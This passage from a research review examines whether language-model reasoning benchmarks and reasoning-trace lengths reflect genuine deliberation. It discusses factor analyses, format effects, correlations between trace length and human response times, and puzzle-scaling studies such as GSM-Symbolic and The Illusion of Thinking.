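A narrower label might work better. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies item response theory to planning problems alone and reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) estimates knowledge and reasoning separately in several scientific fields. The two estimates were broadly correlated, but retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients for making it) required far more reasoning than knowledge of the field would predict. An average over many benchmarks could easily hide such an exception.

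The results for refusal show that the method can find a distinction. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Model rankings on the two kinds of benchmark correlated at −0.42, and no other pair of labels gained as much from being treated as separate abilities.

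But this distinction was easy to find. A model that refuses almost everything does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal, so the same tendency raises one score and lowers the other. The version with one shared ability can only move both scores in the same direction, so it predicts badly. To separate reasoning from knowledge, the method would have to detect two abilities that rise together as models improve, which is much harder.

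### The effect of format

Bias benchmarks show the clearest sign of method variance in the study. Several of them score gender and race separately. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, by an average of 0.72.

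Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate, based on whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with a fixed correct answer, and free response judged by another language model. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for the label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer improved the prediction.

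This has less to do with reasoning scores than it may seem. A language model judged all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Because the refusal label and the scoring format nearly coincide, their effects are hard to separate statistically. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, produced rankings more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of other refusal tests, but it is only one benchmark. Reasoning benchmarks are either multiple choice or free response with a fixed answer, and the researchers found no such clear division between those two formats.

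One can isolate the effect of format by asking the same questions both ways. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this with 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They calculated how much a model gains from seeing the options, beyond what it would gain by guessing:

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

$A_{MC}$ is the accuracy with $k$ options, and $A_{FT}$ is the accuracy on the same questions without options. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options will score about 70% with four options if it picks at random on the rest. If it actually scores 80%, $E$ is the difference, 0.10.

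Raman and colleagues found that large models scored well above their free-response results when they could write a trace after seeing the options. When models had to reason before they saw the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-response scores. A trace can therefore increase method variance, because it lets a model work on the options as well as the question. The model may still have deliberated. Putting each option into an equation to see which one fits is a series of steps that are about the problem and determine the answer. But it is a different skill from solving the equation, so the score overstates how well the model would do without the options.

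### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

Desai and colleagues also checked whether individual benchmarks had the right label. One benchmark, BBQ, consists of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it overlooks that the text doesn't give enough information to answer.

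BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is consistent with Burnell and colleagues' early factor analysis, in which a test of social bias belonged to the reasoning factor. By contrast, in the same check, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench fitted its own label much better than any capability label.

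BBQ accuracy may not reflect reasoning in particular, though. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in similar orders, so any test that depends on general ability would look like a reasoning test in this comparison. Either way, a model could improve its BBQ accuracy just by becoming more capable, which is a problem for claims about bias. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

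### Attempts at a full matrix

Researchers have built fully crossed matrices with language models, but for personality rather than reasoning. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) had models play invented characters and measured six facets of personality, such as respectfulness, by three methods. It ran 360 tests of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Two methods agreed on a facet better than chance in 99% of the tests, but this agreement was stronger than the correlations between different facets measured by the same method in only 71%. So convergent evidence was much easier to get than discriminant evidence, even in a study designed to provide both.

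*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating language models in general. It represents each answer as a point in a space of meanings. The traits are how unstable a model's answers are, where they lie (on a political map, for instance) and how wide a range of views they cover. The methods include paraphrasing a question, translating it and prolonging the conversation. However, the framework assigns each measure to one trait and one method, so it does not cross traits with methods as Campbell and Fiske's matrix does. The paper also says the framework is invalid for logic, arithmetic and code, where a tiny change to the text, such as replacing a plus with a minus, can completely change the result. The framework therefore cannot help to separate reasoning from knowledge.

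### Scores without traces

Desai and colleagues could have missed a reasoning ability in their comparison. Their labels are broad, and a different grouping might have produced a clearer division. They also point out that they left a dominant general ability in the data, which could hide a smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge. They suggest removing it statistically in future work, but subtracting a common component can itself create negative correlations, as it did in Krakauer's analysis.

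Unreliable scores may also have hidden part of a difference. The sample included only 30 questions from the MATH benchmark, and versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters both scored 10% on them. The base versions of these models had scored 11% and 26% in HELM.

The most important limitation for the claim that models deliberate is that most of the models had no room to write a trace. On multiple-choice questions, they typically had to respond with only a letter, and the usual limit was five tokens. For short free answers the limit was ten, and even on MATH they had to give only the final answer. GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, was an exception, where models had to write a step-by-step solution in a few short sentences. The sample did include some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. But the results mainly show what "reasoning" scores measure when models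 answer at once, and provide little evidence about thinking modes.

Some evidence suggests that traces affect the two kinds of benchmark differently. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 24 benchmarks into those that mainly require recalling facts and those that mainly require operations such as calculation or comparison. They ran 16 open models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With the instruction, 14 models had a higher average score on the reasoning benchmarks, and nine had a higher average score on the knowledge benchmarks. Only the change in reasoning scores was statistically significant.

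An experiment like this can reveal a difference that correlations miss. For example, the same pupils may come top in a class in both arithmetic and spelling, but scrap paper will still help them more with arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues tested whether each kind of score changed, but not whether reasoning scores rose more than knowledge scores. Format may also explain part of the result. The free-response mathematics benchmarks are all in the reasoning group, and a model that cannot work out a free-response answer has no options to guess from. To rule out format, researchers would have to compare the effect of a trace on reasoning and knowledge questions in the same format.

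## Convergent evidence from people: trace length and human response times

Most models in Desai and colleagues' comparison had no room to write a trace, so their scores could not show whether traces get longer when a problem demands more work. Researchers have studied this by comparing the length of a model's traces with the time people take on the same problems. The correlation between the two is called cost alignment. If a model deliberates, it should write longer traces for problems that need more steps, and people should also take longer to solve them. Psychologists have long used response time as an indirect measure of mental work, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes the proposal to use trace length the same way.

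### The seven-task study

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared people with DeepSeek-R1. An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in PNAS in November 2025 covered seven tasks: sums in numerals, sums in words, syllogisms, judgments of whether statements are consistent, problems about relations, intuitive judgments about everyday situations, and ARC. In ARC, people see pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid.

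The researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the model. As MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, the time a model takes depends more on the computer it runs on than on the problem. Studies of this kind usually correlate the logarithms of the two measures:

$$r = \text{Corr}(\log C_i, \log T_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of tokens in the trace for problem $i$, and $T_i$ is the average time people spend on it. Taking logarithms makes an increase from 100 to 200 tokens count as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

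Within a task, trace length and people's response times had an average correlation of 0.57, so trace length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. Across tasks, the correlation between the average number of tokens and the average response time was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. The findings held in five other open-weight reasoning models. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News that the convergence was striking because developers do not care whether their models solve problems as people do.

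The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven points. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to nearly 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the tasks differ in many ways besides how much thought they need. For example, people answer an ARC problem by filling in a grid cell by cell, and a model may write out the same grid several times. Human response times and model traces would then both be long on ARC even if the rule were easy to work out.

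The correlations within tasks are better evidence, since the problems in a task have the same format, though not always the same length.

### Removing the effect of problem length

A longer problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to restate, and R1 usually begins its traces by restating the problem. Response times and trace lengths could therefore correlate even if every problem required the same amount of thought.

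Partial correlation can test whether problem length explains the correlation between people's response times and the number of tokens a model produces. Researchers predict people's times from problem length and record how far each time falls above or below the prediction. They do the same for token counts, then correlate the two sets of differences. The formula is the same one that removes the effect of model size from the correlation between two benchmarks, with problem length in place of model size.

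Suppose trace tokens and human response time correlate at 0.60, problem length and response time at 0.67, and problem length and tokens at 0.50. Problem length alone would produce a correlation of 0.50 × 0.67, or about 0.34, between tokens and response time. The partial correlation, controlling for problem length, is 0.265 / 0.643, or about 0.41. So among problems of the same length, those with longer traces still tend to take people longer, but the link is weaker than the raw correlation of 0.60.

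Controlling for problem length can also remove too much. A sum with three numbers takes longer to read than a sum with two, but it also needs an extra step. The control removes that real difference in difficulty along with the difference in reading time.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used this correction with 160 short puzzles and 120 people. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for something. In one puzzle, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something seem like part of the act. People choose between two explanations of what happened. The correct one is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the other is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

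Arthur chose problems like the puzzle about Alec because their form doesn't show how hard they are. With syllogisms, a model might learn from its training text that certain forms go with long solutions, and write more whenever one appears.

Puzzle length correlated at 0.67 with the time people took. After Arthur controlled for puzzle length, trace length still correlated with people's times in all seven reasoning models, at 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur told to think step by step. Arthur concludes that traces capture something beyond ordinary text generation, because every reasoning model had a higher correlation than V3. However, the fairest comparison is between V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. R1's correlation was 0.33, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

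People and models also found the same puzzles hard. People were right 82.5% of the time on puzzles that R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that models had not simply memorised the answers. But when people do no better than chance on a two-option question, the official answer may be debatable. An ambiguous puzzle would slow people down and lengthen models' traces, even if neither people nor models made progress by continuing.

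#### Noise in both measures

Chance variation lowers all of these correlations. When Arthur averaged trace lengths over 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, with some randomness in its word choice, the model's partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. People's response times also vary, and Arthur estimated their reliability at 0.86, which limits how much of the variation any model could explain. The best model explained 30% of the variation, or about 35% of what was possible.

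Averaging can also make a weak link look strong. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared people with six reasoning models on decisions about offensive posts. When a model's trace was twice as long, people took between 6% and 21% longer, depending on the model. The post features that the researchers varied explained only 6.6% of the variation in individual decision times, so even a perfect measure of those features would correlate with individual times at 0.26. But average times for each kind of decision followed trace length closely. Averaging may have had the same effect on the results for de Varda and colleagues' seven tasks.

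### Three objections and the replies

PNAS published three letters in 2026 that criticised de Varda and colleagues' study, each with a reply.

#### Does a longer trace do anything?

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that the study was only observational. They ran the model GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks under five conditions, including low, medium and high effort settings and one with the trace removed. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. In a further comparison using 12 addition problems, people took longer with two-digit numbers than with one-digit numbers, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

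They argue that if trace length reflected human-like reasoning, more tokens should have made the model more accurate, and two-digit sums should have produced much longer traces. They suggest that the models learned from training data in which harder problems came with longer solutions. A model could then write more for a problem that looks hard, even if the extra text doesn't help solve it.

The expectation that extra time improves accuracy is too strong for easy tasks. Extra time does not help an adult with 8 + 7, even though the same adult needs longer for 48 + 37. Reasoning models get nearly all the arithmetic problems right, so a higher effort setting can barely improve their accuracy. It may help on harder material. In Arthur's study, more effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the puzzles.

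The condition without a trace is more damaging to the claim of deliberation. If a model can solve most of these tasks without its trace, then it does not need the steps in the trace to find the answer, however well their number matches people's response times. Cost alignment would still need explaining, but deliberation, the most natural explanation, would be less plausible.

De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect what makes a problem complex. Vankov and colleagues had also pointed out that models produce long traces for trivial problems such as 2 + 2. According to the reply, a model writes some minimum amount for any problem and adds to it as problems get harder, which would explain why token counts don't distinguish well among the easiest sums.

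#### Does the trace reflect the computation?

In another letter, Yueqing Hu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked whether traces are a cognitive cost or "performative scaffolding", meaning text that influences what the model writes next without faithfully representing the computation behind it. Hu suggested that training may reward features of the text itself as well as the final answer, and recommended varying the length of traces and measuring the effect on accuracy.

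Kambhampati's group had raised a similar doubt. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues point out that people who treat trace length as an amount of thinking assume that harder problems get longer traces. They studied models trained on traces of formal procedures, where the complexity of each problem is known. They describe the correlation between trace length and complexity as brittle.

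De Varda and colleagues replied that traces can predict how long people think without being faithful. People's spoken accounts of their thinking are not fully reliable either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form that is not language.

The reply is a good defence of the correlation, because the length of a trace may indicate how much computation a model did even if the trace doesn't describe that computation. But deliberation requires the steps to determine the answer. If computation outside the trace determines it instead, the trace itself would not be the deliberation.

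Text that a model writes can affect its answer by affecting what it writes next, even if the text gives a false account of how the model reached that answer, so scaffolding is not quite the opposite of deliberation. Hu's objection is compatible with either, and a correlation with human response times cannot show which one is occurring.

#### Does similar behaviour imply a similar mechanism?

Marin Dujmović's letter argues that two systems can behave alike but work differently. It gives the example of a bird and a car, which both take longer on longer journeys but move by different mechanisms.

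De Varda and colleagues accept that they have not shown a common mechanism. They describe the alignment as an empirical phenomenon that deserves an explanation, and place it at the rational level rather than the algorithmic level. The rational level concerns what a problem demands of anyone who solves it efficiently, and the algorithmic level concerns the steps a particular solver takes. For example, any sensible way of sorting playing cards takes longer with a bigger pack, so two people using different methods will both take longer on the bigger packs.

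This makes the claim easier to defend but less relevant to whether models deliberate, which depends on how a model gets from a problem to an answer. The alignment between trace length and human response times counts against the simplest version of mere verbosity, in which length has nothing to do with the problem, but not against Vankov and colleagues' version, in which a model has learned how long a solution to each kind of problem should look.

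### Changing the effort setting

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) later tested the alignment by running two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC. They reasoned that if the alignment reflects something real about how the models compute, it should stay the same across effort settings.

Within tasks, trace length correlated positively with human response times at every setting, with correlations ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. Across the six task averages, the correlation was about 0.89 each time, so the match between tasks does not depend on ARC alone.

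But the effort setting had barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, they were about as long at high effort as at low effort, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had written that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if this happened. They nevertheless interpret the result as showing that the setting limits how much a model may write, while training has already fixed how it divides its tokens among problems. That may be right, but the experiment does not test it. They also argue that a coincidental correlation would be unlikely to survive an intervention, but this argument is weak because the intervention changed so little.

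Their Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, are also inconclusive. A value below one third would have been moderate evidence that effort makes no difference to alignment, but theirs were between 0.41 and 0.43.

Their comparison of easy and hard sums is more informative. They tested four things that make arithmetic harder for people: subtraction instead of addition, carrying, a third number, and a second digit. The harder version got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Since effort made almost no difference on arithmetic, these amount to 16 comparisons, each made three times. Some of the harder versions were also longer to write down, and the researchers did not control for length.

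Comparing sums with and without carrying avoids that problem, because 27 + 15 requires carrying and 22 + 15 does not, but they are equally long. People were significantly slower at sums with carrying when the numbers were written as numerals, but not when they were written as words. The larger model also wrote significantly more for sums with carrying in numerals. Hu and Wang argue that a general tendency to write a lot is unlikely to produce such a specific pattern. This is a fair argument against verbosity as the explanation, but the smaller model reproduced the pattern less well, and a significant result in one format and not in the other does not establish that the two formats differ.

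The finding also qualifies the comparison by Vankov and colleagues, who saw no clear difference between one-digit and two-digit sums. The extra digit may affect the model's traces too little to detect with 12 problems, while its effect on people is large enough to see.

### Copying traces from another model

If models match people's response times because they copied solutions of the right length, then a model trained purely by copying should match those times well. Developers often make small reasoning models this way, using distillation, in which they train a student model to imitate traces written by a strong teacher model.

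Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared student models with their teachers on the six tasks. The students still wrote long traces, but the average correlation between trace length and people's response times was 0.34 for the students, compared with 0.64 for the teachers.

Hu and Wang conclude from this that reinforcement learning produces a human-like pattern of trace lengths and that imitation fails to pass it on. The drop is some evidence against Vankov and colleagues' explanation, because the students were trained on the teachers' longer and shorter solutions but did not reproduce the pattern well. However, a student is usually a weaker model, and different problems may be hard for it. Its trace lengths may also vary more erratically, which would lower the correlation without any change in how it works.

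The role of reinforcement learning is also less clear than they suggest. In Arthur's study, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 had a partial correlation of 0.20 with people's response times, so a weak match does not seem to require training as a reasoning model.

### Judging words that do not exist

The match between trace length and human response times does not extend to every task that takes people time. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of 50 questions about invented Italian words. Sixty Italian speakers had answered each question. In one set, people chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is closer to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the other set, they chose which of two real words was closer in meaning to an invented one.

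The researchers gave the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini with two different prompts, which produced eight correlations between tokens and human response times. These ranged from −0.10 to 0.28. Only the highest was statistically significant (p = 0.046), and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. None of R1's correlations was reliable. o4-mini wrote more on questions that divided people, but only in one of the two experiments. Chen and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a general correspondence between tokens and human effort.

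The pseudoword study had only 50 questions, though, so any correlation below about 0.28 would not be statistically significant. Some reasoning models in Arthur's study had partial correlations around that size, so the pseudoword study could have missed a correlation just as large.

The task also differs from the others in that people had to choose by intuition, and no steps lead to a right answer. The models did not seem to share the intuition either. When both options were invented words, R1 agreed with people about as often as chance, and it gave the same answer in all three runs on about half of the questions or fewer. If people and a model use different cues, there is no reason for the model's trace lengths to match people's response times. The result therefore limits how far trace length can serve as a measure of human effort, but it is little evidence about whether models deliberate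 on problems that have steps.

### Attempts that succeed and attempts that fail

People and models can agree on which problems are hard and still differ in how much work they do on them. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, calls the agreement "difficulty registration" and the decision about how much work to do "deliberation allocation". The study reanalyses data on three of de Varda and colleagues' tasks, with six reasoning models.

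To separate the two, Wang compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. In outline, the analysis is:

$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the length of an attempt, in seconds or tokens, and $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ accounts for the usual length of attempts at that problem. A positive $\beta$ means that successful attempts are longer than failed ones.

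Without $\gamma_{\text{item}}$, the result can be misleading. On ARC, people solve easy problems more often and more quickly, which lowers the average time for successes. But on any one problem, people who solve it tend to spend longer than those who fail. The two tendencies nearly cancel, so comparing all successes with all failures shows hardly any difference in time.

The table converts Wang's estimates of $\beta$ into percentages.

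| Task | People: successful attempts compared with failed ones | Models: successful attempts compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgments | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
| Relational problems, people and models analysed separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
| Relational problems, people and models analysed together | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

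On ARC, models' traces tended to be longer on tasks that people found harder, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models that Wang compared in this way, but −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. However, people who failed had often stopped early, while models that failed had usually written more. People's action records suggest that some gave up, since the median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the fastest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

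The pattern is less certain on relational problems, where each model made only five to eight mistakes and the result depends on the analysis. When Wang estimated the usual trace length for each problem from the models alone, successful traces were longer, just as people took longer when they succeeded. When the baseline also included the much larger human sample, successful traces were shorter. The difference between people and models persists in this joint analysis, but it would be wrong to say that models write more when they fail, whatever the kind of task.

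The ARC result has its own limitations. The models rarely succeeded, with QwQ-32B, for example, solving 20 of 400 problems. The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each problem, so the estimates for models come from comparing different models on the same problem. These estimates cannot show whether a single model writes more when it fails.

Wang explains the difference through the value of further work. A solver in state $s_t$ should continue if the expected gain from one more step is greater than its cost $\kappa$:

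$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t] > \kappa$$

$V(s_t)$ is the value of stopping now and giving the best answer available. Someone who sees no way forward on a grid puzzle expects little from another minute and gives up. The data fit two explanations of why a model continues: its training has made another step seem worthwhile, or, as Hu suggested, training rewarded longer text for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

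Compared with successful traces of similar length, failed traces also contained more expressions of doubt on ARC, such as "wait" and "hmm", and more repeated phrases on relational problems. Some of the extra length of failed traces may therefore contribute little to finding an answer. But DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong, so this is not limited to models trained to write traces.

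Persisting too long is not evidence against deliberation, since people can also work carefully on a problem they will never solve. Wang's results instead call into question whether similar effort implies similar control over thinking. A person who gives up on a puzzle after 20 seconds and a model that writes thousands of tokens before getting it wrong may both have found it hard, and this would count as agreement in a correlation across problems.

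## Separating reasoning from recall and surface cues

A model could match people's response times just because it has learned which problems usually come with long solutions. Ruling this out takes discriminant evidence, from tests where a model that deliberates should produce different results from one that relies on recall or surface cues. Researchers build such tests by altering problems that models have probably seen, by making one kind of puzzle gradually harder, or by using problems with unpublished answers.

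### Altered copies of known problems

A model that has only memorised the answer to a word problem should fail when the numbers change, while one that works through the steps should do about as well as before.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested this on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with variable names and numbers, then filled them in to make 50 new sets of the 100 questions, which need the same steps as the originals. They also made harder versions by adding one or two conditions to each question, and another version by adding a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The table gives the accuracy of four models in percent.

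| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse when the names and numbers in the questions were changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original questions were in the training data. They propose that models imitate reasoning steps from their training text and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

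For the strongest models, though, new names and numbers made little difference. One way to judge a drop is to treat the original questions as one more set, and calculate how far its score lies from the average of the 50 new ones:

$$z = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - \text{mean}(A_1, \dots, A_{50})}{\text{std}(A_1, \dots, A_{50})}$$

For o1-preview, this ratio is (96.0 − 92.7) / 1.82, or about 1.8, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 14. The ratio is close to zero for GPT-4o and 2.6 for Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the drops significant for most models, but they treated the original score as exact. They accept that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of critics who prefer a different test. The numbers in the new questions were also slightly larger than in the originals. The published results seem to contain errors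 too, since two versions of Gemma 7B have identical scores on the new questions but scored 50% and 33% on the originals.

The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Surface matching predicts this kind of mistake, because school problems that mention a smaller group often require subtraction.

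Some of the remarks are less clearly irrelevant. For example, another question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. Pupils used to problems without spare information might also try to use the donation, but the study has no results from people. A model that takes a wrong step may also still be deliberating. o1-mini's subtraction was a step about kiwis, and its answer followed from that step. The mistake calls into question how the model chose the step.

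Misleading wording still led models to wrong answers in 2026. *BrainBench* (2026) groups riddles by the kind of trap they contain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 73%, on riddles with a hidden physical constraint. GPT-5.4 in thinking mode had the lowest score, 47%, on riddles that depend on a negation or an exception, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o Mini had the highest, 73%. These scores are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 answers, too few to rank the models reliably.

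### Right answers from unintended rules

Surface matching can also produce right answers, which makes it harder to detect. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models scored very well on a collection of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" instead of the ideas the puzzles were meant to test.

In a puzzle where the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, the largest shape in every example might also have the highest colour code. A model could then get the right grid by comparing colour codes. Researchers can detect this by asking the model for the rule as well as the answer, or by adding a grid on which the two rules give different results.

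When a model uses an unintended rule, that is good evidence that it has not grasped the intended concept. It is weaker evidence that the model did not deliberate, because it may have found the rule by comparing the examples step by step.

### Raising the difficulty step by step

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) looked for the point at which models fail, using four puzzles with simple rules and adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The other puzzles involve swapping two groups of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with somebody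 else's agent.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255. All the reasoning models fell to near-zero accuracy on every puzzle as its size increased. Their reasoning traces grew longer until about the size at which accuracy collapsed and then became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

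Two other results relate more directly to recall. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle, models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

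#### Disputes about the design

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, points out that some of the river crossings had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the models' answers to these puzzles counted as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases. The objection is correct but changes little, because most of the models already failed with three pairs.

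Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes about 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks. He attributes this to models stopping before reaching the limit. One output from somebody else's replication includes the line "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early cannot explain the illegal moves in the Apple experiments, where the first mistake with eight disks came at around move 40.

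Another objection is that the models could not use tools. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. Their reply is convincing here, because a model can recite a textbook program without working anything out.

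Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describe a case that is harder to explain by recall. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini a river crossing with 20 pairs and let it run code. When its first plan failed in its own simulation, it switched to another, which worked. Without tools, the same model had declared some solvable crossings "logically impossible". This is only one case, but we would expect a model that deliberates to revise a plan that fails a check.

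#### Small errors and sudden collapse

Khan and colleagues also point out that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $m$ moves without a mistake is:

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^m$$

A model that makes one mistake in every 370 moves on average will solve the puzzle 71% of the time with seven disks, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, but the model's error rate per move is the same at every size.

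The calculation implies that even a careful solver with a small, constant error rate would show a steep fall in accuracy on any puzzle whose solution doubles in length at each step. This undermines a common interpretation of these experiments. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that accuracy should fall gradually if models carry out a real algorithm and abruptly if they match patterns.

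A constant error rate does not explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude's first mistake came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, so its error rate seems to depend on puzzle size as well as number of moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) offers another explanation. At each size, the model tended to settle on one pattern, and its success depended on whether that pattern happened to be correct.

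The contrast between the Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing is also ambiguous. The river puzzle is probably less familiar, but it also requires more search, since the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. To separate the effects of familiarity and search, researchers would need an unfamiliar puzzle that requires little search, or a familiar one that requires a lot.

Eventual failure also doesn't show that a model never deliberated. A person who loses track of the disks at move 100 may have thought about each of the first 99 moves. The shorter traces on the hardest puzzles could mean that the models gave up, as people seem to have done on ARC in the data Wang reanalysed.

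#### Newer models

A replication by researchers at CSIC-UPM, a robotics centre in Spain, confirmed much of what Apple observed but disputed the interpretation, according to The Decoder. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and blamed them on a peculiarity in the training of outdated models. He said the problem does not affect models from GPT-5.5 on, but added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so he may not have been relying on a rerun of the puzzles.

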